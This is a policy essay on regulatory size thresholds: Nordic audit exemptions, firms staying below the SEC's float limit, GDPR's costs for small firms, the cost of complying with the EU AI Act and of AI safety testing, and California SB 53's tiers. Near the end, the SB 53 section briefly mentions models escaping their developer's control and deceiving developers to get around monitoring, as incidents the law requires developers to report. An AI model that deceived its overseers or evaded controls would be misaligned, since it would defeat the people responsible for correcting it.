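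In 2012, Denmark let small holding companies go without an audit and let other small companies choose an "extended review", which is cheaper than a full audit. *Rediscovering the value of SME audit*, by the European accountants' federation Accountancy Europe, reports that the Swedish verdict prompted Denmark to begin a similar investigation. The resulting *Report on relief of the statutory audit obligation* (2019), by the Danish national auditor Rigsrevisionen, examined whether two ministries had done enough to counter the unintended consequences of the lighter rules. Because it mainly reviews the ministries' work, it is no substitute for the Norwegian inspections.

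Företagarna's *Höjd gräns för revisionsplikt skulle spara företagen miljardbelopp* (2026), from a Swedish small-business association, lists the current limits across Europe.

| | Employees | Total assets | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, no audit | 3 | €136,000 | €271,000 |
| Norway, no audit | 10 | €2.3 million | €597,000 |
| Denmark, no audit or review | 12 | €536,000 | €1.07 million |
| Denmark, extended review instead of audit | 50 | €7.4 million | €14.9 million |
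| Highest limits EU law allows | 50 | €7.5 million | €15 million |

A Norwegian company must stay below all three limits to be exempt from the audit, while a Swedish one may exceed one of them. Norway's limits did not change between 2021 and 2026. Denmark raised its upper limits for assets and sales by 25% in that period, matching the EU's 2023 inflation adjustment to its own limits.

Denmark and Norway treat some companies more strictly. Denmark has special rules for holding companies and for "risk trades". Norway requires an audit of every pharmacy and law practice, according to the Brønnøysund Register Centre's *Audit requirements for limited companies*. Norway has no such rule for restaurants or hairdressers, though *Abolition of Statutory Audit Obligation of Small Limited Liability Companies in Norway* (2018) asked whether trades prone to tax evasion should lose the exemption. Norwegian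 tax authorities can order an individual company to have an audit. This puts the cost on companies that have caused concern, but the authorities must first notice them without an auditor's help.

### Swedish policy since 2017

Sweden reconsidered the exemption because criminal gangs were using companies to launder money and cheat the welfare system. The government appointed an inquiry, Utredningen om bolaget som brottsverktyg, which published *Bolag och brott* (2023). By then about 500,000 limited companies, some of them inactive, had no auditor. The inquiry took no position on whether to restore compulsory audits. It considered narrower requirements, such as audits only in certain trades or a choice between an auditor and an authorised accounting consultant, but concluded that none would do enough to prevent crime. It said that if compulsory audits came back, they should cover every limited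 company.

The Norwegian results suggest that accounting consultants help remedy careless bookkeeping. Consultants are less likely to curb deliberate crime, which the inquiry was trying to address, because the owner hires them to prepare the accounts.

Regelrådet's *Yttrande över Bolag och brott* (2023), an opinion from the state body that reviews the cost of new rules, reports that restoring the audit duty could cost companies up to SEK 11 billion a year. That is about SEK 22,000 for each company without an auditor, more than twice the 2017 estimate of the fee. Auditors were so scarce that the duty could not have applied to existing companies until 2030. The exemption had helped shrink the profession, which made the exemption harder to reverse.

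In autumn 2024 the government again found too little reason to restore audits. Civilutskottet's *Associationsrätt* records that parliament's committee on civil law agreed in March 2026 and rejected proposals from the Social Democrats. However, Regeringen's *Uppdrag att göra en översyn av systemet för finansiell rapportering* (2026) orders several agencies to analyse why financial reports are unreliable, compare reforms in other Nordic countries and propose improvements.

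### The case for leaving the choice to companies

Business groups have opposed compulsory audits throughout. Svenskt Näringsliv's *Skrivelse angående Riksrevisionens kommande granskning av revisionspliktens avskaffande för mindre aktiebolag* (2016), a letter from the main employers' organisation, disputed the link with economic crime before the evaluation had begun. Four of the experts attached to the 2023 inquiry, all from business or accounting associations, dissented, arguing that hundreds of thousands of companies would pay for a service they did not need, with no proven effect on crime. The inquiry conceded that audits are a poorly targeted way to fight crime, since honest companies bear most of the cost.

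Defenders can also point out that 40% of eligible companies still had an auditor in 2015, while only about 6% of exempt American companies obtain an attestation. About 11,000 of those eligible companies had changed their articles of association so that they could drop the audit, but kept it. This suggests that many owners find an audit useful, perhaps because it reassures a lender. Habit is probably part of the reason too. About half of the companies founded before the reform, which had to take a formal decision to remove their auditor, kept one. Only about 30% of those founded later had one, though new companies also tend to be smaller.

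Företagarna wants Sweden to exempt more companies. It calculates that raising the staff limit to ten would save SEK 1.3 billion a year, based on 44,000 companies with five to nine employees each paying SEK 30,000 for an audit. This estimate is too high, because many of those companies would still exceed the limits for both assets and sales unless those limits rose too, and not all of them would drop their audits. If 60% did, as in the first reform, the saving would be about SEK 0.8 billion.

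The association has a stronger argument about inflation. Sweden has not adjusted its limits since 2010, and prices have risen by 30% to 35%, so the exemption now covers smaller companies than parliament intended. Correcting for this would raise the sales limit from SEK 3 million to about SEK 4 million. A government inquiry in 2021 suggested looking into a limit of SEK 20 million, which would need a justification other than inflation.

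## Firms that hold down their size to stay exempt

A company close to a size limit can partly control which side it falls on. Suppose a hypothetical duty costs $200,000 a year and begins at $100 million in revenue, and a company keeps 10 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit. A company heading for $101 million can turn away just over $1 million in sales, losing about $100,000 in profit but saving the $200,000. A company heading for $102 million would lose $200,000 either way. A company heading for $150 million would have to give up $5 million in profit to avoid the duty, so it will grow and comply.

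If many companies act this way, there will be unusually many just below the line and unusually few just above it. Economists call the crowding below the line bunching. To measure it, they sort companies into narrow size bands and fit a smooth curve to the counts in the bands well away from the line. The curve estimates how many companies would be near the line without the duty. The counts here are also invented.

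| Yearly revenue | Companies counted | Companies expected from the curve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $85–90 million | 112 | 111 | +1 |
| $90–95 million | 102 | 103 | −1 |
| $95–100 million | 133 | 95 | +38 |
| $100–105 million | 50 | 88 | −38 |
| $105–110 million | 82 | 81 | +1 |

Just below the $100 million threshold, the curve predicts 19 companies for each $1 million of revenue, so the 38 extra companies are as many as would normally fall within a $2 million range. If every company responds to the threshold, the extra companies would otherwise have had revenue of $100 million to $102 million. If only half of all companies can or will adjust their revenue, the 38 must come from a range twice as wide, up to about $104 million.

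Bunching alone is not enough to estimate what the duty costs. In this example, giving up $2 million in sales costs a company $200,000 because its profit margin is 10%. With a margin of 1%, the same bunching would imply a duty costing $20,000. And if companies could not control their revenue, they would not bunch, however expensive the duty was.

### Companies near the $75 million line

Researchers have paid most attention to the $75 million public float threshold, below which US listed companies need no auditor attestation. The SEC measures float on one day a year, the last business day of the company's second fiscal quarter. A company can stay under the threshold by having fewer shares held by outsiders or a lower share price on that day.

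*Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) found that exempt companies did several of these things. Its difference-in-differences design compared changes after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act at exempt companies with changes at slightly larger ones that already had to comply. The larger companies had little reason to shrink, because until December 2005 they could regain the exemption only if both their float and revenue stayed below $25 million for two years.

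In a 2008 draft of the paper, Gao and colleagues report that exempt companies with a float of at least $45 million cut investment by 3.3% of their assets relative to smaller exempt companies. The larger companies were also more likely to pay cash to shareholders, and their outside shares fell in number by about 4% relative to the smaller companies. In the second fiscal quarter, just before the test date, the share of bad news in exempt companies' announcements rose by 29 percentage points relative to the comparison group. Exempt companies were also less likely to report higher earnings in that quarter, and their earnings tended to recover in the next one.

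Some of these results are shaky. The bad-news figure, for example, comes from only 175 company-quarters. But the companies' chance of being below $75 million a year later rose by 8.5 percentage points relative to the comparison group, so their efforts to stay small seem to have worked. The study cannot show whether managers were saving shareholders money or protecting themselves from scrutiny.

Gao and colleagues found no clear fall in share offerings, perhaps because their database missed many small ones. Weber and Yang found one when they looked only at companies that raised outside money. They report in *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values*, their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that exempt companies became 19.1 percentage points less likely to issue shares, and correspondingly more likely to borrow, relative to a control group. Across the whole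 sample, 47% of companies raising money issued shares. Borrowing lets a company keep investing without adding to its float, but it also raises the risk of bankruptcy, which is already high among small companies.

### Putting a price on staying exempt

Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory costs of being public*, found companies bunching below three float thresholds and used this to estimate what the rules cost. They agree with Weber and Yang that companies mainly replaced shares with debt. Unlike Gao and colleagues, they found no difference in investment between companies just below and just above the thresholds. If companies can use debt instead of shares, they have little need to cut investment, so the harm to growth may be smaller than Gao and colleagues' study suggests.

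Their method starts from research on what it costs a company to carry too much debt. For a company that would otherwise choose a float of z, the yearly cost of staying below a threshold T is

cost of staying below = c × z × (1 − T/z)²

where c depends on interest rates and the company's finances. The researchers estimate the float of the company for which staying below and complying cost the same. The formula then gives the cost of complying. Ewens and colleagues give these figures in a 2022 version of the paper.

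| Float threshold | What begins above it | Years studied | Float the borderline company would otherwise have | Inferred yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | Fuller disclosure | 1994–2007 | $27 million | $26,000 |
| $75 million | Section 404 and earlier filing deadlines | 2003–2007 | $95 million | $122,000 |
| $700 million | Duties that emerging growth companies avoid | 2012–2018 | $838 million | $713,000 |

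These costs are net of the benefits a company expects for itself, such as cheaper capital, because those benefits give it less reason to avoid compliance. The figures exclude benefits to anyone else. The $122,000 is within the range of estimates for what attestation adds to audit fees, though it covers more duties and an earlier period.

In the published version, the three sets of rules together cost the median listed company 4.3% of its market value, counting current and future years. The estimate ranges from 2.1% to 6.3% under other assumptions about how costs vary with company size.

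### Why the bunching faded

*Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* (Dharmapala, 2023) found much less avoidance at the $75 million line. It used floats from annual reports for 1993 to 2015 and found no bunching before 2003. From 2003 to 2015, companies reported a float between $66 million and $75 million 1,272 times, against an expected 1,121. Of the 151 extra reports, 146 came from 2003 to 2009, or about 21 a year. Only five came from 2010 to 2015, which is indistinguishable from none, and a true excess above 44 in those years is unlikely. SEC data running to 2020 also show little bunching.

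The count has a flaw, since only 56 reports are missing above the line. Dharmapala instead based the expected curve on the years before 2003 and scaled it so that the number of extra reports below the line matched the number missing above it. Both then came to about 107, which makes the bunching look even more modest.

Even for 2003 to 2009, Dharmapala estimates that companies gave up at most about $1.6 million of float. The borderline company in Ewens and colleagues' calculation gave up $20 million. Their formula squares the amount given up, so starting that company with a float of $76.6 million instead of $95 million would cut the inferred cost from $122,000 a year to about $1,000.

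Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about how many companies react to the line. Dharmapala's $1.6 million applies if every company near the line reacts. Ewens and colleagues allow for companies that cannot react, so they attribute the bunching to fewer companies, each moving further. They also study only 2003 to 2007, when bunching was strongest, and estimate the expected distribution differently. Both studies find that some companies avoided the line in the early years, but the dollar cost is much less certain.

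The simplest explanation for the later decline is that compliance became cheaper as companies and auditors gained experience. Crossing the $75 million threshold also added less work after 2007, when exempt companies had to start assessing their own controls anyway. From 2012, many newly listed companies were exempt well above the threshold, so they did not need to stay below it to keep the exemption. However, lighter disclosure rules began to cover companies up to the same threshold in 2008, which should have made staying below it more attractive.

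Dharmapala suggests that before 2010, companies may have stayed below the float limit partly because they did not know what else the SEC might require above it, and because the exemption was hard to regain once lost. The companies best able to hold down their float may also have done so early and then outgrown the limit.

This doesn't prove that the cost of complying disappeared. Bunching would fade even with compliance costs unchanged if holding down float became harder, perhaps because share prices were rising. GAO found that audit fees still rose at companies that lost their exemption between 2020 and 2022. The lack of bunching is better evidence that the $75 million threshold no longer holds back many companies than that compliance is cheap.

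### Private firms and banks

Private firms in Europe also stay below size thresholds, not only to avoid paperwork but also to keep financial information private. *Size management by European private firms to minimize proprietary costs of disclosure* (Bernard, Burgstahler and Kaya, 2018) covers 12 countries where firms above a certain size must publish an income statement, have an audit or both. It estimates that at least 8% of firms that would otherwise be just above a disclosure threshold shrink to avoid publishing an income statement, and that at least 4% do so to avoid an audit.

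Publishing the statement takes almost no extra work, because these firms already prepare full accounts for their owners and the tax authorities. They seem to fear that competitors will read it. Profitable and fast-growing firms were more likely to hold down their size, which fits this explanation. A duty to disclose can therefore be a burden even if filing the document is free.

Firms that kept their assets down to avoid publishing an income statement gave up about 6.5% of those assets on average. A firm can reduce its assets by selling unpaid invoices at a discount and using the money to repay debt, which Bernard and colleagues estimate would cost about 8% of a year's earnings. To keep staff numbers down, firms can pay overtime or use agency workers. They can also outsource work or, at greater expense, split the business in two.

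Banks respond differently because they expect to outgrow the limit. The Dodd-Frank Act imposed extra requirements on banks with more than $10 billion in assets. Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021), in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, found that banks took in deposits more slowly as they approached the $10 billion limit, then passed it by buying other banks. Of 93 banks that had reached $8 billion before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016.

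Counting the banks that stay small would miss most of this effect. While banks held down their size, they earned a lower return on their assets and their investment portfolios grew more slowly, although the researchers found no comparable change in small-business lending. The banks then bought others that were larger and riskier than usual targets, so the exemption threshold may have encouraged riskier takeovers.

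Raising a threshold may not quickly restore the investment that companies gave up to stay below it. In 2018 the SEC raised the float limit for its lighter disclosure rules from $75 million to $250 million. Voelcker's MIT thesis, *Persistent Costs of Disclosure Exemption Regulation* (2022), found that companies that had sacrificed investment to stay small did not reverse this for at least two years. This result is hard to reconcile with Dharmapala's, since few companies seemed to be avoiding the old threshold by then. Slow investment planning could explain a delay, but not why so many companies would have been limiting their investment before the change.

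### Making thresholds less tempting to avoid

Lawmakers can replace one large jump in duties with several smaller ones. In Ewens and colleagues' model, if a duty were divided into four equally costly steps, a company would go roughly half as far to stay below each one. About twice as many companies would hold down their size in total, because there would be four thresholds to avoid, but the total cost of avoidance would fall by about half. This works only if lawmakers can divide the duty, because four steps that each require a new compliance system could cost more than a single large one.

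Averaging a company's size over several years makes it harder to stay exempt by shrinking briefly. Suppose a company has floats of $80 million, $80 million and $74 million in three successive years. A test on the last figure alone would exempt it from a duty that begins at $75 million, but a test on its three-year average of $78 million would not. Many European countries instead move a firm into a higher category only after it exceeds two of three limits for two years in a row. Bernard and colleagues found that firms still held down their size under these rules. A firm can stay in the lower category by dipping below the limits every second year, whereas an average would also count the years when it exceeded them.

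A grace period gives a growing company time to prepare and spreads out the initial costs of compliance. The company also gains less by shrinking slightly to stay exempt, because the duty would not have begun immediately anyway. But it still has a reason to limit its size if the grace period is about to end.

Rules for regaining an exemption need similar care. After December 2005, a company that had crossed the $75 million line had to fall below $50 million to become exempt again. This gap, like the narrower one in the SEC's 2020 revenue test, keeps companies from switching back and forth. But it also makes the exemption harder to regain, which gives companies more reason to avoid crossing the line.

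How easily a company can stay under a limit also depends on what the limit measures. Ewens and colleagues consider revenue much harder to manipulate than float. The $10 billion rule counts the assets of a whole banking group, so owners cannot escape it by splitting the group into smaller banks. Fewer companies can avoid a duty that uses measures like these, but those that do may cause more harm, because a company near a revenue limit may have to turn away customers, while one near a float limit can swap shares for debt and carry on as before.

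## What compliance costs small firms, from data protection to AI testing

In Bradford's model, a rule costs a small firm more, relative to its size, than a large one. Audit fees at listed companies fit this pattern, but they reflect only one duty. Wage records from across the US economy show a different pattern.

### Wages spent on regulatory work

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, estimated how much of their wage bills firms spend on complying with regulation. They identified 829 tasks that involve regulation in a database of 19,636 work tasks, then used these to estimate the share of time each occupation spends on such tasks, which is 34% for compliance officers. They applied these shares to pay records from about 1.2 million workplaces for 2002 to 2014.

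The average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on regulatory work by a narrow definition and 3.33% by a broad one that includes tax compliance. By the narrow definition, the share was about 1.1% at the smallest firms and 1.67% at mid-sized firms with around 500 employees. At the average wage in the data, that is roughly $480 a worker at the smallest firms and $730 at mid-sized ones. In the published version, by Trebbi and Zhang, the share is 18% higher at mid-sized firms than at the largest.

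Mid-sized firms spend the most on compliance relative to their wages. The share is lower at the largest firms, probably because of fixed costs, since these firms give the work to specialists who do it more efficiently. Specialists' share of regulatory spending nearly triples between firms with 50 employees and firms with 5,000.

Below 500 employees, lighter rules seem to outweigh this effect. Small firms might also spend less on compliance because inspectors rarely visit them, so Trebbi and colleagues checked which tasks firms did more of when agencies added rules, and which they did more of when agencies hired more enforcement staff. The gap in compliance spending between the smallest and mid-sized firms is 0.57 percentage points, and tasks that respond to new rules account for 0.55 of those points. This is good evidence that exemptions are the main cause, but the split is approximate because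 about a third of the tasks did not clearly belong to either group, and the researchers counted half of each one in each group.

The estimates leave out payments to outside lawyers and accountants. Surveys put outside advisers at 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, so Trebbi and colleagues consider the omission minor. It may matter more for small firms without compliance staff. Pay records also miss the unpaid time owners spend on paperwork. The study does not separate the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up systems, which burdens new firms most.

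### The claim that the smallest firms pay most

American business groups have long cited much larger figures. The Small Business Administration's *The Impact of Federal Regulatory Costs on Small Firms* (2010) put the cost of federal rules at $10,585 per employee in firms with fewer than 20 staff, 36% more than in firms with at least 500. Nicole and Mark Crain, who wrote that report, later produced new estimates for the National Association of Manufacturers. The 2022 figures below come from Crain and Crain (2023), *The Cost of Federal Regulation to the U.S. Economy*.

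| Type of rule | Cost per employee, fewer than 50 staff | Cost per employee, 100 or more staff |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | $5,600 | $8,500 |
| Environmental | $6,000 | $1,800 |
| Tax compliance | $1,900 | $1,000 |
| Workplace safety and homeland security | $1,200 | $800 |
| All federal rules | $14,700 | $12,200 |

The total for small firms is about 30 times the $480 per worker that Trebbi and colleagues' figures imply. Much of the difference comes from the first row, which estimates the national output lost to rules on trade, prices and markets. A firm does not pay this cost in wages, and may not pay it at all.

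Critics attacked the 2010 report's estimate for economic rules, which made up 70% of its $1.75 trillion national total and rested on a World Bank index of how people rate each country's regulation. Crain and Crain estimated how much richer the United States would be with a score of 2.5, which they treated as the best possible. Aart Kraay, one of the economists who built the index, told them that it has no maximum and measures the quality of regulation rather than the amount. The Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of an Estimate of the Total Costs of Federal Regulations* calculated that using the score of Ireland, the top-scoring country, instead of 2.5 would cut the estimated cost of economic rules from $1.236 trillion to about $448 billion. It also noted that Crain and Crain used only the highest figure when agencies had given a range for the cost of other rules.

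Crain and Crain maintained that they had read the index correctly. But Shapiro, Ruttenberg and Goodwin complained in *Setting the Record Straight* (2011) that Crain and Crain would not share their data, and that one of the report's two reviewers had sent only a line of praise. In 2013 the office that had commissioned the report distanced itself from its estimate that regulations cost $1.75 trillion a year, according to Government Executive's *Regulations May Not Really Cost $1.75 Trillion a Year, SBA Office Concedes* (2013).

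These criticisms weaken the total more than the claim about small firms. In the 2023 figures, economic rules cost large firms more per worker, so a smaller estimate for those rules would widen the gap between small and large firms. But the gap depends on environmental rules, without which small firms would pay about $8,700 a worker and large ones $10,300.

The size comparison has a different weakness, because Crain and Crain estimate national costs first and then divide them among industries and firm sizes. Trebbi and colleagues use records of individual workplaces, so their study is the better guide to what firms spend now. But neither study measures what small firms would spend if they lost their exemptions, which a lawmaker needs to know when choosing a threshold.

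### Data protection and small technology firms

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and limits how firms collect and use personal data. It covers firms anywhere in the world that serve people in the EU. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is larger, so a firm with annual revenue of €10 million could be fined up to twice that revenue.

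The GDPR took effect for almost everyone on the same day, so researchers have few unaffected firms for comparison. In a review of the research, Johnson (2024) concludes that the law reduced firms' profits, drove some out of the market and discouraged others from entering. The share of this harm that fell on small firms is less certain.

A rule can hurt small firms by leading their customers to drop them. Websites hire outside vendors to show advertisements, count visitors and host videos, which often involves handling personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked the vendors on more than 27,000 websites during 2018, browsing as if from France. One week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the sites were using 15% fewer vendors. They were more likely to keep the big ones, so market concentration rose by 17%,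 and Google and Facebook gained share.

Overall, both changes had disappeared by the end of the year. But in advertising, which regulators had criticised most, sites still used 6% fewer vendors and concentration was still 6.3% higher. The study has no clean control group, and the use of vendors had been growing for years, so a lasting effect may not be visible in the later figures. The sudden change in the first week is more convincing, since three-quarters of the drop came within two days of the deadline.

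An exemption for small vendors might not have prevented this. A website that fears a fine will prefer a supplier it trusts to obey the law, and that trust depends only partly on the supplier's own legal duties. A small AI developer could have the same problem if its business customers wanted safety tests that the law did not require it to run.

App developers seem to have had a harder time. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47%. The study attributes both changes to the GDPR and estimates that the loss of new apps would eventually reduce the benefit users get from the market by about a third.

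A reply from the University of Oxford (2022) gives a strong reason to doubt that the GDPR made a third of the apps in Google's store unviable. Google had begun clearing out old and low-quality apps, and its store lost more than 116,000 in one day in late March 2018, two months before the law applied. Apple's store had no similar collapse, losing about 8% of its apps before the law and 10% over the quarters that followed. Apple's apps are not an untreated control group, because the GDPR covered them too, but if the law had made a third of Google's apps unviable, many of Apple's should have gone as well.

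Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in 2019. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Administrative burdens troubled 85% of them, and 36% said they did not know the details of the law well enough. The survey missed developers who had already quit, so it may understate the harm. It is still better evidence that the law drove out some apps than the count from the store, which also depends on what Google deleted.

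Neither result compares small developers with large ones. Frey and Presidente made that comparison for profits, measuring exposure to the GDPR by the share of output that each industry in each country sold to the EU. An early version of their paper, *The GDPR effect*, reported that profits fell by 8% and sales by 2% on average at companies targeting EU markets. According to Tech Monitor, profits fell by 4.6% at large IT firms and by about 12% at small ones.

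The published estimate is much lower. Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, found that technology firms' profits fell by 2.1% but their sales did not fall. That fall in profits is less than half the early figure for large IT firms alone, so the 12% estimate for small firms is probably too high. Since sales did not fall, the harm seems to have come through higher costs, which would put small firms at a disadvantage.

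### An exemption with too many exceptions

Few GDPR rules depend on a firm's size, but the regulation excuses organisations with fewer than 250 employees from keeping a written record of what personal data they hold, why they hold it and who receives it.

The record-keeping exemption does not cover data use that could put people's rights at risk, involves sensitive information such as health records, or is more than occasional. Almost every employer processes payroll each month, which is more than occasional, so even a shop with five staff has to keep some records. Checking whether the exemption applies also requires the owner to examine how the shop uses data, which is much of the work of making the record.

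In May 2025 the European Commission proposed raising the limit for the record-keeping exemption to 750 employees. Organisations below the limit would have to keep records only for data use likely to pose a high risk, so running a regular payroll would no longer disqualify them from the exemption. This rule is better targeted than a limit on staff alone, because small firms with risky data use would still have to keep records. But firms would still have to judge their own risk, and a firm that keeps no records may judge it badly.

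### Two estimates for the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) repeat two widely used estimates of the cost of complying, up to 17% of development costs and up to €400,000. They argue that costs this high give companies a reason to look for loopholes. Both estimates are usually quoted with too little context.

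*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) attributes the 17% to Laurer and colleagues, whose 2021 article explained a cost study for the European Commission. The study estimated that meeting the act's requirements would add about €29,000 to the cost of a hypothetical high-risk system that costs €170,000 to develop. It assumed that the developer had none of the documentation, data checks or human oversight that a careful company would have anyway. Laurer and colleagues wrote partly to correct critics who had applied the percentage to all spending on AI.

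Even among high-risk systems, the 17% figure does not apply to every system. If most of the €29,000 is a fixed cost, the same work would add less than 2% to the cost of a €1.7 million system and more than 50% to the cost of a €50,000 one.

Marino and Lane cite a 2024 article by Koh and colleagues for the €400,000 figure, which had already appeared in a 2021 report by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF. Most of it is the cost of a quality management system, meaning a company's written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. The Commission's study had estimated that a company without one would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to run it. The highest set-up cost plus one year of running costs comes to about €400,000. A company would pay this once, not for each AI system it sold, and a maker of medical devices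 would already have most of the quality management system in place.

*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that in 2021 the Commission expected companies to pay at most €10,000, but has since admitted that several of its estimates could be too low. Much of the fortyfold difference between €10,000 and €400,000 depends on how much of the work a company would do without the law. The higher figure may be more relevant for setting a threshold, because new and small companies are the least likely to have formal procedures already.

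The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the act would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of this would come from dropping the requirement that companies make sure their staff understand AI. Extending the act's existing relief for small firms to somewhat larger ones would save only €2.5 million.

None of these estimates covers tests for dangerous abilities. They date from the act's first draft, which had no separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots.

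### What testing and reporting cost

AI developers seldom publish what they spend on such tests, so the closest public figures are for general tests of ability. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor et al., 2025) tested nine models on nine sets of tasks in areas such as coding and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each.

Writing good tests costs more than running them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measured the difficulty of its HCAST tasks (2025) by timing skilled people, who worked on them for more than 1,500 hours in total. At an assumed $100 an hour, the timing alone would cost more than $150,000. But other developers can reuse finished tasks, so a small company need not pay for its own. Testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons may cost even more, since it can require scientists and secure facilities.

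A developer's yearly bill for safety duties has three parts:

yearly cost = D + n × M + u × U

D is the fixed cost per developer, such as writing a safety plan, getting legal advice and setting up a way to report incidents. M is the cost per model of tests, an outside evaluation and a published report, and n is the number of models released that year. The last part grows with use. U could be the number of conversations, and u the average cost per conversation of monitoring for misuse and investigating suspected cases.

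The last part burdens a small developer least, because a model with few users needs little monitoring. The other two parts are the F in Bradford's formula. The following example leaves out monitoring and uses invented costs for a developer that releases one model in a year.

| Item | Cost | Share of a $5 million training budget | Share of a $500 million training budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan and legal advice (per developer) | $150,000 | 3% | 0.03% |
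| Tests for dangerous abilities (per model) | $100,000 | 2% | 0.02% |
| Outside evaluator (per model) | $150,000 | 3% | 0.03% |
| Safety report (per model) | $50,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Total | $450,000 | 9% | 0.09% |

As a share of the training budget, the bill is a hundred times larger for the small developer. In practice the gap would be smaller, because a more capable model needs more tests and a large developer has more to report. But even if the large developer spent ten times as much, $4.5 million, that would be only 0.9% of its training budget. If the small developer also spends $5 million beyond training, on salaries and failed experiments, the bill falls to 4.5% of its total costs.

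The number of models a company releases can matter as much as its size. Suppose the small developer divides its $5 million among five models at $1 million each. It pays D once and M five times, for a total of $1.65 million, or 33% of its training budget. A duty that applied to every model would push such a company to release fewer. A law can avoid this by letting one evaluation cover several similar models, or by requiring tests only above a certain amount of computing power. California's duties begin at 10^26 operations, far more than a $5 million training run uses, so they would not apply to this developer.

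The cost of an outside evaluator is the hardest to predict. Few organisations have the expertise, and a developer with one model a year to test has little bargaining power. The developer may also have to pay its own staff to give the evaluator access and answer questions, so the full cost, as with attestation, could be much higher than the fee.

### Whether AI tools reduce the bill

AI models can already run tests, grade answers and draft reports, so compliance should become cheaper. Marino and Lane argue that software will eventually have to do most of this work, because AI systems change too fast for people to keep checking them by hand. They describe one program that would check a system against the law and another that would fix any problems.

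Their paper is a research plan and does not measure any savings. It describes a checking program that would need complete and current information about a system's training data, human oversight and security, including some that belongs to other companies. If the program wrongly approved a system, the developer could be fined and people could be hurt. A small company with patchy records would have to organise them before using the program, so the first savings may go to large developers.

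Progress in AI can also make testing more expensive. In 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, spent about $2,770 running OpenAI's o1 through seven standard tests. The same tests had cost about $110 for GPT-4o, an older model that does not write out long reasoning before it answers. Tests in which a model works for hours on one task cost even more, and they best show whether it could carry out a cyberattack alone. Prices for a given level of ability have fallen quickly, but a developer has to test its newest model, which may use far more computing power per answer.

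AI tools are probably reducing the cost of drafting and grading, while the cost of running the tests depends on how capable the model is. A small developer whose model is well behind the best can use cheap tests that others have already built. If AI tools and shared tests cut its compliance bill from $450,000 to $225,000, the bill would fall from 9% of its training budget to 4.5%. The duty would then be worth imposing on smaller developers too, so a threshold based on today's costs could soon exempt too many of them.

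## Two tiers of duties in American frontier AI law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places some duties on all frontier AI developers and many more on large ones. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

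The duties concern catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The table follows the text of the act in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

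| | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Report on each new model | Contact details, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Also summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Safety framework | None | Write, publish and follow one, review it yearly and explain major changes within 30 days |
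| Risks from the company's own use of its models | None | Send the state a summary of any assessment, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to the state within 15 days, and to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Same |
| Public statements | Nothing materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk | Nor about whether the company follows its framework |
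| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against safety staff, who must be told their rights | Also an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the employee |
| Civil penalty | None in the act | Up to $1 million per violation |

A smaller frontier developer can meet its reporting duty with a web page that contains no information about danger. Most companies already publish a model's release date, languages and intended uses to attract customers, so the duty requires little extra work from them and gives the public little information.

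SB 53 does not directly require even large developers to evaluate their models. A large developer has to describe how it assesses whether its models have dangerous abilities and then do what it has described, so a company that commits to few tests has to run only those few. The bill prescribes no particular standard, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators.

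The duty to report incidents is also narrow. A developer must report the theft of a model's weights (its parameters) or a loss of control of a model only if it causes death or injury. The developer must also report any harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes. Without actual harm, it must report only a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

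The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under the act. Safety staff at a company of either size can sue over retaliation, and prosecutors might be able to use a more general statute, but otherwise the lower tier's duties are close to voluntary. Even for the smallest company in the upper tier, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of yearly revenue.

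### How the line moved

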